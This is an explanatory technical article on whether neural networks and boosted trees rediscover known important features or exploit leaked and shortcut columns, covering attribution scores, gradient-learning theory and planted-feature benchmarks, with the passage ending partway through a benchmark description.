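# Do Gradient-Trained Models Find the Features That Matter Unprompted? Telling Discovery from Leakage

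## What it means for a model to find a feature unprompted

Neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees are two widely used kinds of gradient-based model. They learn by following the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Each model learns to predict a label from a set of input features, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the bases of a DNA sequence. Researchers usually want to know which features the trained model relies on. They run an attribution method, which scores how much each feature contributed to the model's output, and average the scores over many examples to rank the features by importance.

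The features a model ranks as most important are very often ones that specialists already know. A feature is domain-critical when evidence from the field, independent of the model, shows that it matters for the outcome. A rediscovery happens when a model comes to rely on such a feature although nobody marked it as important during training. Researchers like to report rediscoveries because a model that found on its own what specialists took decades to establish may also deserve some trust on features that nobody has studied yet. Whether it does depends on how the model came to rank the known feature so highly.

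### A known risk factor in first place

*Integrating 72-h BUN/Cr trajectories with interpretable machine learning for 28-day mortality* describes a boosted-tree model that predicts which stroke patients will die within 28 days. Across 841 test patients, age made the largest average contribution, 0.487 on the log-odds scale, ahead of glucose (0.296) and delirium (0.207). A shift of 0.487 multiplies or divides the odds of death by about 1.6. The case is useful because doctors already know that age matters here. At least six explanations fit the same ranking. The examples below are suppositions about how such a ranking could arise, not findings about this study.

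- The model learned the real relation. Older patients die more often after a stroke, and the model picked that up in roughly the form it has.
- Age is a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the feature that matters. It could stand in for frailty, which few hospital tables record well.
- Age is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data because of how people collected them, and that fails elsewhere. If one hospital took both the oldest and the gravest cases by referral, age would partly mark the hospital.
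- Data leaked. Leakage is the use, in training or evaluation, of information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. Glucose gives the clearer example: an average over the whole stay would include readings from a dying patient's last hours, and the high rank would still look like a medical confirmation.
- The attribution method misreports the model. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) applied two ways of computing the same kind of score to one model of ten-year survival. For a handful of patients one method gave age a value about 50 per cent larger than the other did, and in one comparison the methods disagreed on which feature came out largest.
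- The match is luck, either in the training run or in the comparison with what experts know.

Several of these can hold at once. Age can be a real risk factor whose score a shortcut has inflated.

A model's top-ranked features can match the medical literature by luck, and this possibility usually gets too little attention. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) checks the three highest-scoring features for each disease against the medical literature to show that the models are trustworthy. But health surveys include questions about smoking and blood pressure because people already suspect that these are linked to disease. If the literature linked four in five survey columns to the disease, a random ranking would pass the check on all three features about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

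Luck is not a plausible explanation for why models find age in particular. *Prediction of mortality risk of health checkup participants using machine learning-based models* reports that boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression all ranked age first and sex second, but differed on lower ranks. *A Multicohort Machine Learning Framework to Predict Mortality in Elderly Patients* found that age ranked first in three ageing surveys, while the other ranks varied. This agreement does little to rule out the other explanations, though, because a proxy can rank highly across models and surveys just as well as a cause can. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) similarly notes that stability across tasks can reflect consistent data collection rather than clinical relevance.

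A model can also rank an expected feature highly but use it differently from how an expert would. In *Predicting 1-year mortality of patients with diabetes mellitus in Kazakhstan*, high blood pressure ranks third, as a doctor might expect, but in the 2016 cohort its absence was associated with higher predicted mortality. Someone who compared only the feature names would miss this and count the result as a success. Perhaps a recorded diagnosis marks patients who see a doctor regularly, but this is a guess.

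A model's match with earlier findings is stronger evidence of discovery when it extends to details. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, trained boosted trees on 47,261 people and 151 features from a US health survey. The trend in predicted risk changed at serum albumin levels near 35 and 43 grams per litre, the two cut-offs that an earlier epidemiological study had used. A model is unlikely to match both the direction of an effect and two thresholds by chance, although the researchers read the curve with those numbers in mind.

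### How the models are fitted

A neural network is a formula $f_\theta(x)$ with many adjustable numbers $\theta$, called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $y_i$ is the label and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, so the step goes in the opposite direction. The seed is a number that fixes the random starting weights and the random order of the examples for one training run.

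Gradient boosting follows the gradient too, but it adjusts predictions where a neural network adjusts weights. It begins with a constant prediction $F_0$ and adds small decision trees. Before tree $m$, the program computes for every example the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction:

$$r_i = -\left.\frac{\partial \ell(y_i, F)}{\partial F}\right|_{F=F_{m-1}(x_i)}, \qquad F_m = F_{m-1} + \nu\, h_m$$

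The new tree $h_m$ learns to predict the $r_i$ from the input features, and a small factor $\nu$ scales down its contribution. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual logarithmic loss, $r_i$ is the label minus the predicted probability. If the model gave a patient a 0.2 probability of death, the target is +0.8 if the patient died and −0.2 if the patient survived. Each split in the tree uses the column and cut-off that best separate high targets from low ones. Popular programs such as XGBoost refine this with second derivatives.

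Real models combine many such steps. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used 6,765 trees, each at most four splits deep, to model the risk of death among 14,407 people with 79 features. Neither procedure requires anyone to specify which column matters. A feature enters the model because it lowers the loss, regardless of why it does so.

### The importance scores

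One small example illustrates all the scores. It has four equally common kinds of patient, described by two yes-or-no features, old ($x_1$) and high glucose ($x_2$). The outcome is measured in risk points, $y = 2x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, so young patients have 0 points, old patients without high glucose have 2, and old patients with high glucose have 4. A neural network has learned this formula exactly, and a small regression tree has learned the same value for each kind of patient.

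The input gradient is the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly, $|\partial f / \partial x_j|$. For the old patient with high glucose, it is 4 for age and 2 for glucose. For a young patient, the glucose slope is 0, although the model uses glucose. Slopes also vanish where a network classifies with very high confidence. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, found that gradient maps of handwritten zeros were nearly blank for the digits their network classified with the highest confidence.

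Integrated gradients get round this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

With the young, normal-glucose patient as baseline, the slopes along the line are $2+2\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. Their averages, 3 and 1, sum to 4, the difference between the two predictions. Both gradient scores suit neural networks but not trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

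SHAP averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{1}{p\binom{p-1}{|S|}}\big[V(S\cup\{j\}) - V(S)\big]$$

$V(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $p$ is the number of features. With nothing known, the average is 1.5 points. Learning that the patient is old raises it to 3, and then learning that their glucose is high raises it to 4. In the opposite order, glucose raises the average to 2 and age then raises it to 4. The SHAP value for age is therefore the mean of 1.5 and 2, which is 1.75, and the value for glucose is the mean of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. A SHAP ranking normally orders features by their mean absolute SHAP value over all patients.

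Permutation importance needs the labels as well. It replaces a feature with values drawn from other patients, written $\tilde X_j$, and measures how much the loss $L$ grows. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give it as

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. A related score drops the column altogether, refits the model and compares the losses. Permutation measures marginal importance, the effect of disturbing a feature on its own. Dropping and refitting measures conditional importance, what a feature adds given what the other features already tell.

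A feature's tree gain is the total drop in fitting error across all splits on that feature, and its split count is the number of those splits. In the example, the squared errors around the overall mean add up to 11. Splitting on age removes 9 of that, and splitting the old patients on glucose removes the remaining 2.

| Score | Old | High glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, old patient with high glucose | 4 | 2 |
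| Integrated gradients, same patient | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP, same patient | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, all patients | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 5 | 1 |
| Drop and refit, squared error | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tree gain | 9 | 2 |
| Split count | 1 | 1 |

Even with a perfect model, two independent features and no noise, age's importance ranges from equal to glucose's to five times as great.

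### Three claims that a ranking can support

"Age is important" can mean that age predicts death in the data, that the model relies on age, or that age matters in the world. Raskutti and colleagues turn these meanings into checkable conditions. A feature predicts the outcome when the two are statistically dependent, either alone or given the other columns. A model relies on a feature when changing only that feature can change the output. On the strictest reading, a feature matters in the world when setting it to a different value would change the distribution of the outcome. Someone choosing a drug target needs a feature that meets this last condition, though a weaker condition can be enough for doctors who want a warning sign.

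A model can rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a feature $X_1$ that has nothing to do with the outcome $Y$, add an exact copy $X_2$, and consider the model $f = x_1 - x_2$. The output is always 0 and the expected squared error is 1. Permuting $X_1$ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, giving $X_1$ an importance of 2. Correlated inputs can have the same effect in trained models. A linear model in their simulation contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two irrelevant features.

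The opposite case occurs in the survey model of Qiu and colleagues, where arm circumference ranks 4th and body mass index 56th. The two carry similar information about death, so the low rank shows only that the model made little use of body mass index. Causes can also drop out of a ranking. If age affected stroke survival only through heart and kidney function, and the data included perfect measurements of both, removing age would not make the predictions less accurate. A feature can also predict an outcome very well without causing it, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

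| Score | Claim it addresses | What a zero leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The model relies on the feature near one input | Reliance elsewhere |
| Integrated gradients | The model relies on it between baseline and input | Rises and falls that cancel |
| SHAP | The model relies on it, averaged over orders | Contributions of opposite sign that cancel |
| Permutation importance | The model's accuracy relies on it | A predictive feature that the model ignores |
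| Drop and refit | It predicts the outcome beyond the other columns | A predictive feature with a duplicate |
| Tree gain, split count | No single claim; they record how the program built the trees | A predictive feature that lost its splits to a duplicate |

Cancellation can arise in realistic cases. Qiu and colleagues found a U-shaped relation between uric acid and five-year mortality. If a smooth model had that shape, and the baseline and the patient were on opposite arms of the U with the same predicted mortality, uric acid would get an integrated gradient of zero. The SHAP entry describes the model if $V$ is the model's average output, but predictive value if $V$ is based on the loss.

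No row establishes the claim about the world. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) write in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research interprets "the model, not the world". *Explainable artificial intelligence model predicting the risk of all-cause mortality*, a study of diabetes patients, gives the same warning about its own SHAP ranking. Randomisation can support a claim about the world. Raskutti and colleagues show that when an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, dependence between the feature and the outcome coincides with a causal effect under standard conditions, but patient records seldom come from such experiments.

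In practice, researchers rely heavily on the scores that describe the model. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) counted 56 studies that reported an explanation method. SHAP appeared in 26 of them, impurity-based importance (a form of tree gain) in 16, model coefficients in 10 and perturbation scores in 3.

### How unprompted is unprompted?

People choose the label a model is trained to predict, and a model of death within 28 days can rely on different features than a model of death within ten years. In Qiu and colleagues' survey data, platelet count ranked 75th for one-year mortality and 12th for ten-year mortality.

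People also choose the columns, which probably matters more. In the diabetes study, age ranked first among ten features that had already passed a selection step, so the model had little room for error. Ranking first among the 2,185 features in a hospital dataset that Lundberg and colleagues used would be stronger evidence of discovery. Even then, the table contains age as a finished quantity, and the model only has to weight it. A network that works from raw pixels or DNA bases has to construct the feature first, so a rediscovery there is much less prompted.

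Some prompting is described deep in a paper's methods section. Qiu and colleagues used a procedure that grouped redundant features and discarded the weaker ones, but they kept age and gender out of the grouping and added them back by hand each time. They therefore chose to include age in the reduced model, though they did not choose its rank. Architecture also influences which features a model finds. A convolutional network favours local patterns because it applies the same small filter across the whole image, and an ordinary decision tree splits on one column at a time.

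Prompting can even happen after training. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods for largely superficial reasons, such as whether the output matched their prior intuition. An analyst who tries several methods and keeps the one that looks right is using expert knowledge to select the ranking.

Searches inside a network carry a similar risk. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many units, few of which are active at once. Posner and colleagues describe work that applied sparse autoencoders to models of protein sequences and found units that correspond to binding sites and structural motifs. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require labeled binding sites, so in that respect the finding is about as unprompted as a finding can be. But people choose afterwards which known concepts to compare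 with the units, and the more units and concepts they compare, the more matches will occur by chance.

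## Theory of which features gradient training finds first

Gradient training can find relevant inputs because the very first gradient already carries information about them. The simplest case is a linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x_j$ with all weights starting at zero, inputs that average zero, and the loss $\tfrac12(y-f(x))^2$. The first training step changes weight $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,x_j\big] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, y)$$

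The weight on an input unrelated to the label does not change, apart from sampling noise. With 10,000 examples and variables scaled to variance one, the estimated covariances of 100 irrelevant inputs will rarely exceed 0.04 in magnitude, so an input with a covariance of 0.3 stands out immediately.

With a hidden layer, the step also depends on the slope of the activation function. If a hidden unit computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ and passes it on with weight $a$, the step for $w_j$ is $\eta\,a\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_j]$. The slope $\sigma'$ varies across examples, which lets a network find inputs that have zero covariance with the label, though more slowly. Boosted trees choose their first split using a quantity similar to this covariance. If a column has two equally common values, coded +1 and −1, a first split on it reduces squared error by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,y)^2$ per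 example.

### An interaction next to a leaked column

Suppose patients get one of two drugs ($x_1=\pm1$) and carry one of two gene variants ($x_2=\pm1$), with all combinations equally common. A patient recovers ($y=1$, otherwise $y=-1$) exactly when the drug suits the variant, meaning $x_1=x_2$, so $y=x_1x_2$. Together the two inputs determine the outcome, but neither covaries with it alone: $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y)=\mathbb{E}[x_1\cdot x_1x_2]=\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0$, and likewise for $x_2$. Suppose the data also include a leaked column $c$, such as a billing code that staff enter after the outcome, which agrees with $y$ for 90% of patients regardless of drug and variant. Its covariance with $y$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$.

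| Column | Covariance with $y$ | Squared error that a first split removes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Gene variant $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Any irrelevant column | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked code $c$ | 0.8 | 64% |
| Product $x_1x_2$, if someone adds it | 1 | 100% |

Both kinds of model learn the billing code first. This doesn't help them find the drug or the variant, because the residual, $y-0.8c$, still has zero covariance with each.

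The exact zeros depend on the balance of the data. If 70% of patients carried the first variant, $\mathbb{E}[x_2]$ and the covariance between drug and recovery would both be 0.4, though training would still find the leaked column first. Real tables are rarely as balanced as the example, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

### The average gradient outer product

The first step shows where training starts. Radhakrishnan and co-workers looked for a formula for where it ends up, and published it in *Science* as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024). They use the average gradient outer product:

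$$G = \frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^\top$$

Here $\nabla f(x_p)$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to every input at example $p$. The $j$-th diagonal entry of $G$ is the average squared slope for input $j$, and the other entries record whether the slopes for two inputs tend to rise together. In the earlier patient example, $y=2x_1+2x_1x_2$ with features coded 0 and 1, the slopes are $2+2x_2$ for age and $2x_1$ for glucose. Averaged over the four kinds of patient, this gives

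$$G=\begin{pmatrix}10&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The central claim is that the weights of a trained network take the same shape. If $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, $h_\ell(x)$ is what enters that layer and $f_\ell$ is the rest of the network from there on, then

$$W_\ell^\top W_\ell \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{p}\nabla f_\ell(h_\ell(x_p))\,\nabla f_\ell(h_\ell(x_p))^\top$$

For the first layer, each diagonal entry on the left side is the sum of the squared weights attached to one input, so the network scales up the inputs that its output is most sensitive to. This isn't true by definition. In their 2022 preprint, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer fixed at random values and one with its first layer trained.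 Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but only the network with the trained first layer concentrated its weights on the pixels around the glasses, and it made far fewer errors on new photographs.

Across 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.85. The published version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extends the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to language models. The proofs cover much less than the experiments. Most assume a first layer that starts at zero, along with a single training example, one or two training steps, or a linear network. The most general proof assumes normally distributed inputs and infinitely wide later layers with random weights. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, proved part of the mechanism in specific high-dimensional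 settings and traced the early dynamics to simple statistics of the inputs and labels. In UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers, claims only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what to use.

The strongest evidence that $G$ captures useful features comes from adding it to a model that cannot otherwise learn features. A kernel machine predicts from an example's similarity to the training examples, using a similarity measure fixed in advance. Radhakrishnan and co-workers fitted one, computed $G$, used $G$ to rescale the inputs, and fitted it again, repeating the process several times. Average accuracy on the 121 tasks was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kind of kernel without rescaling and 82.0% for a random forest, which had been the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison.

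The same loop strengthens a shortcut just as readily. One network in the preprint detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, and $G$ showed that it relied on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. In another test, a small star in the corner of each picture indicated whether it showed a truck or a plane. Accuracy on new pictures stayed near 80% long after the network had fitted its training set, then climbed to 99.4% as the weights concentrated on the star. Anyone watching only the accuracy would have mistaken this rise for the network learning to recognize trucks and planes themselves.

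In the drug example, a model that has learned $0.8c$ has a single nonzero entry in $G$, 0.64 for the billing code. A model that has learned $x_1x_2$ has an entry of 1 for the drug and another for the variant. Each matrix correctly describes its model.

### Sparse parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parities, which generalize $x_1x_2$. In a sparse parity, each example is a list of $n$ random values of ±1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The label is uncorrelated with every single input and with every product except the right one, so identifying most of the $k$ inputs doesn't improve predictions. About $k\log n$ examples contain enough information to identify all $k$. But with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ computational steps, where the exponent grows at least in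 proportion to $k$.

Ordinary networks come fairly close to this limit. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations on problems with up to 30 inputs and $k$ from 2 to 4. Each configuration had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs solved the problem within 100,000 steps. In almost all cases, the error stayed near chance for most of training and then dropped quickly.

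The evidence suggests that the network was not searching at random until it got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The finishing time also depended much more on the random starting weights than on which examples the network saw and in what order.

The plateau is easiest to understand with a single hidden unit that outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All weights start at one. Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the inputs add up to a positive number and 0 otherwise. With the loss $-y\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the unit's output, the first push on weight $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j\,g(x)]$. When $y=x_1x_2$, the first push on $x_1$'s weight is $\mathbb{E}[x_2\,g(x)]$, which is slightly positive because the sum is more often positive when $x_2=+1$. With 101 inputs, the push is about 0.04 on each relevant weight and about 0.0004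 in size on an irrelevant one. The gradient therefore separates relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, but it takes several hundred examples to tell 0.04 from noise. If the leaked billing code replaces one of the irrelevant inputs, the push on its weight is about 0.4, ten times the push on the drug's weight.

For a product of $k$ inputs, the gap shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows like $n^{k-1}$. Barak and colleagues turned this into a full proof for two-layer networks, but only for even $k$, special starting weights of ±1 and very large batches. Training also succeeded in their experiments outside those conditions, even with one example per step. For an idealised architecture and $k\ge3$, they also proved that training spends almost all its time before convergence with an error of at least 49%. A run that is stopped when its validation score no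 longer improves can therefore end on this plateau, where it gives the relevant inputs almost no importance.

### Staircases and leaps

Most real outcomes mix single effects with interactions, and the mixture can make an interaction much easier to learn. Any function of ±1 inputs is a sum of products of inputs, with a coefficient for each product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two such functions of three relevant inputs among $d$:

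$$h_1 = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

A method with fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network can learn $h_2$ from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but it cannot do this for $h_1$. In $h_2$, the term $x_1$ is correlated with the label on its own, so the network learns it first. Once some weights are aligned with $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ produces a gradient on the weights for $x_2$, and the network then learns $x_3$ in the same way. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input. This property is necessary for learning from so few examples, and it is sufficient except for a negligible set of coefficients. The theorem assumes independent, balanced ±1 inputs and a very wide two-layer network in the mean-field regime.

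Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to functions without a staircase by defining a function's leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, which estimates each gradient from a few examples, learns a function of leap $L$ in about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, with one fresh example per step. Each step takes time proportional to $d$, so total time would grow like $d^{\max(L,\,2)}$.

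| Function | Leap | Steps | With $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | $d$ | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ | 5 | $d^4$ | 100,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful, and those are approximate. The researchers trained a network with 100 inputs on a function whose successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages with long plateaus between them, roughly as the formula predicts. Their proof is narrower than the conjecture, covering only certain polynomials of normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with a correction that keeps the weights from growing too large.

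The earlier formula for age and glucose is an easy case. Recoded to ±1, it becomes $1.5+1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.5x_1x_2$, where each input has its own effect and the leap is 1. A risk factor that raises mortality on average in most groups of patients is usually this easy to find, which partly explains why age comes first so often.

Trees depend on the staircase even more. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) studied greedily grown trees with balanced, independent ±1 inputs. They proved that the number of examples a tree needs grows only like $\log d$ when the function has the merged-staircase property (again setting aside exceptional coefficients), and exponentially in $d$ when it doesn't. For $x_1x_2$, a split on the drug becomes useful only after a split on the variant, and vice versa. Neither split has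 any gain at first, so the program picks among all the columns by noise. The exponential lower bound also holds for random forests. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Glasgow that two-layer networks can learn $x_1x_2$ from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$.

This result is asymptotic, so a boosting program that builds thousands of trees on a modest table may well find the pair by chance. With 100 columns, three random splits along a branch include $x_1$ or $x_2$ about 6% of the time. A weak effect from a single feature also helps, but the weaker it is, the more examples a tree needs. For $\alpha x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, Tan and colleagues show that a tree needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ examples, or 400 times some constant when $\alpha=0.05$.

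The leap does not apply to every learning method, because it measures difficulty for those that rely on correlations between the label and functions of the inputs. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) points out that this difficulty can be arbitrarily larger than for methods that can use broader statistics of the data. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a measure for learners that can transform the label first, and proves that this measure never exceeds the older leap for normally distributed inputs. Transforming a yes-or-no label gains nothing by itself, since any function of two values only shifts and rescales them. Reusing examples may matter more in practice. Abbe and co-workers conjecture that, for larger leaps, several passes over the same data reduce the number of examples needed from about $d^{L-1}$ to about $d^{L/2}$.

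### Simplicity bias

So far the hard features had no easy competitor except the billing code. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple features when more complex ones would predict just as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. A column needs one cut-off if high values mean one class and low values the other, and two if it has three slabs, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. If the two outer slabs are equally common, the three-slab column has zero covariance with the label, just like the drug and the variant.

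Shah and colleagues studied a dataset with one simple column and one three-slab column, each perfectly predictive, plus irrelevant noise. They proved that, under their assumptions, a network with one hidden layer reaches a very low test error while its weights on the three-slab column barely move from their starting values. The weights on the simple column end up roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large.

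The bias can persist even when it lowers accuracy. In one of their tests, the simple column could predict at most 95% of labels correctly, while each complex column could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple column and got about 95% of new cases right. When the researchers deleted that column, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%, so a lack of capacity or data hadn't kept them from learning the better features.

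How general this is depends on the definition of "simple". In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had shown the effect mainly on partly artificial data and lacked a general definition of a feature. They gave such a definition and proved the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions of "simple", such as low frequency. It also mentions a proposed mechanism across architectures, in which training moves from plateau to plateau, as in the leap results.

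More data may eventually overcome simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as minimizing the length of the model's description plus the length of a code for the labels given the model. A learner should switch from a shortcut to a complex feature once there is enough data for the feature to shorten the label code by more than it lengthens the model's description. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks adopted features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

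In the drug example, correcting the billing code's errors takes about 0.47 bits per patient, while $x_1x_2$ needs no correction. If the interaction took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the switch would come at around 2,100 patients. If the billing code always matched the outcome, using the interaction instead would save no bits, and no amount of data from the same source would cause a switch. The prediction is therefore least helpful for the worst leaks. It also fits Shah and colleagues' result, because enough data to learn a complex feature on its own may not be enough to displace a simple one.

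### Gradient starvation

An early feature holds back the others partly by using up the gradient. The term for this, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient from each example with respect to the model's output has size $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model currently gives the correct label. An example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore contributes almost no gradient, whichever feature made the model confident.

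In the drug example every force starts at 0.5. The average force towards using $x_1x_2$ is therefore 0.5 too, because $x_1x_2$ always agrees with the label. Once the model has fitted the billing code, it gives 0.9 to the outcome that the code indicates. The force is then 0.1 for the 90% of patients whose code is right and 0.9 for the rest, and the average is

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$$

The signal for the real mechanism has dropped by almost two thirds, and half of what is left comes from the one patient in ten with a wrong code. If the code were right 99% of the time, the average force would be about 0.02. Boosted trees lose signal in the same way, because their targets shrink as the predictions improve. A column that enters the model late has smaller errors left to reduce, so its gain tends to understate what it could have predicted on its own.

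Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined this formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the model's response to $j$ at the end of training. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, for a yes-or-no label and a network so wide that its output is practically linear in its weights. The features in the theorem are directions in the space of the network's gradients, so they don't correspond one to one to columns of a table. In a small experiment with two input dimensions, shifting the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes made the network drop the second dimension almost entirely. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not bring it back.

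The researchers also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the model from becoming extremely confident, so every example continues to influence training. In their linearised analysis, it removes the coupling between features. They note that starvation can also be useful, because not learning the weaker features protects against overfitting if new data share the dominant one. This helps when the dominant feature is genuine, but if it is a leaked column, a test set from the same source also contains the leak, and the model scores well by relying on it.

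### Speed of learning as evidence

The first-step formula depends only on each feature's covariance with the label, so a proxy or shortcut gets the same first update as a cause with equal covariance. Leaked columns often have an especially simple relation to the label, since many record the outcome or something close to it. So if one feature dominates from the first few steps and leaves the others with almost no gradient, it is worth checking how that feature was recorded.

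A feature that a model misses is also hard to interpret, because the possible causes call for different checks. If a shortcut starved the feature of gradient, removing the shortcut and retraining should let the model learn it, as happened for Shah and colleagues. If the feature takes part only in an interaction with a large leap, removing the shortcut won't be enough, and the network needs more steps or more data. A boosted tree may miss it even then. Someone who suspects the interaction can add $x_1x_2$ as its own column. The model will then rank that column first from the start, because its covariance of 1 exceeds the billing code's 0.8, but a person will have discovered the interaction.

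## Experiments with planted features

Nobody has a complete list of the columns that matter in a hospital table, so nobody can check whether a model ranks them correctly. Researchers therefore make their own data. They choose a few columns, write a rule that turns those columns into the label, and fill the remaining columns with values unrelated to the label. They give the model the columns and labels but not the rule, then compare its importance ranking with the columns the rule uses. If the rule uses $p$ columns, a simple score is the percentage of them that appear in the top $p$ places of the ranking.

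A low score can mean that the model never learned the rule, or that it did but the attribution method ranked the features wrongly. Accuracy on new examples usually distinguishes the two cases. When the planted columns are the only source of information about the label, a model that predicts almost perfectly must be using them, so a bad ranking is the attribution method's error. If the model does no better than guessing, it has not learned the rule, so no attribution method could detect it.

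### A few relevant columns among two thousand

The earlier drug example, where neither column predicts anything alone, is one of the rules that Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), planted. They made five datasets of 1,000 examples each. In four of them every column holds random numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers raised the total number of columns in steps to 2,048 by adding irrelevant ones, called decoys. The label is positive under these conditions:

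- Ring: two columns, read as coordinates, give a point inside a ring around the centre.
- XOR: exactly one of two columns is above 0.5. This is the drug example with continuous values.
- Ring or XOR: either condition holds, using four columns in all.
- Ring, XOR or sum: either condition holds, or two further columns plus some noise add up to a large enough number.
- Causal graph: seven columns cause the label, and 74 others only correlate with it through shared causes.

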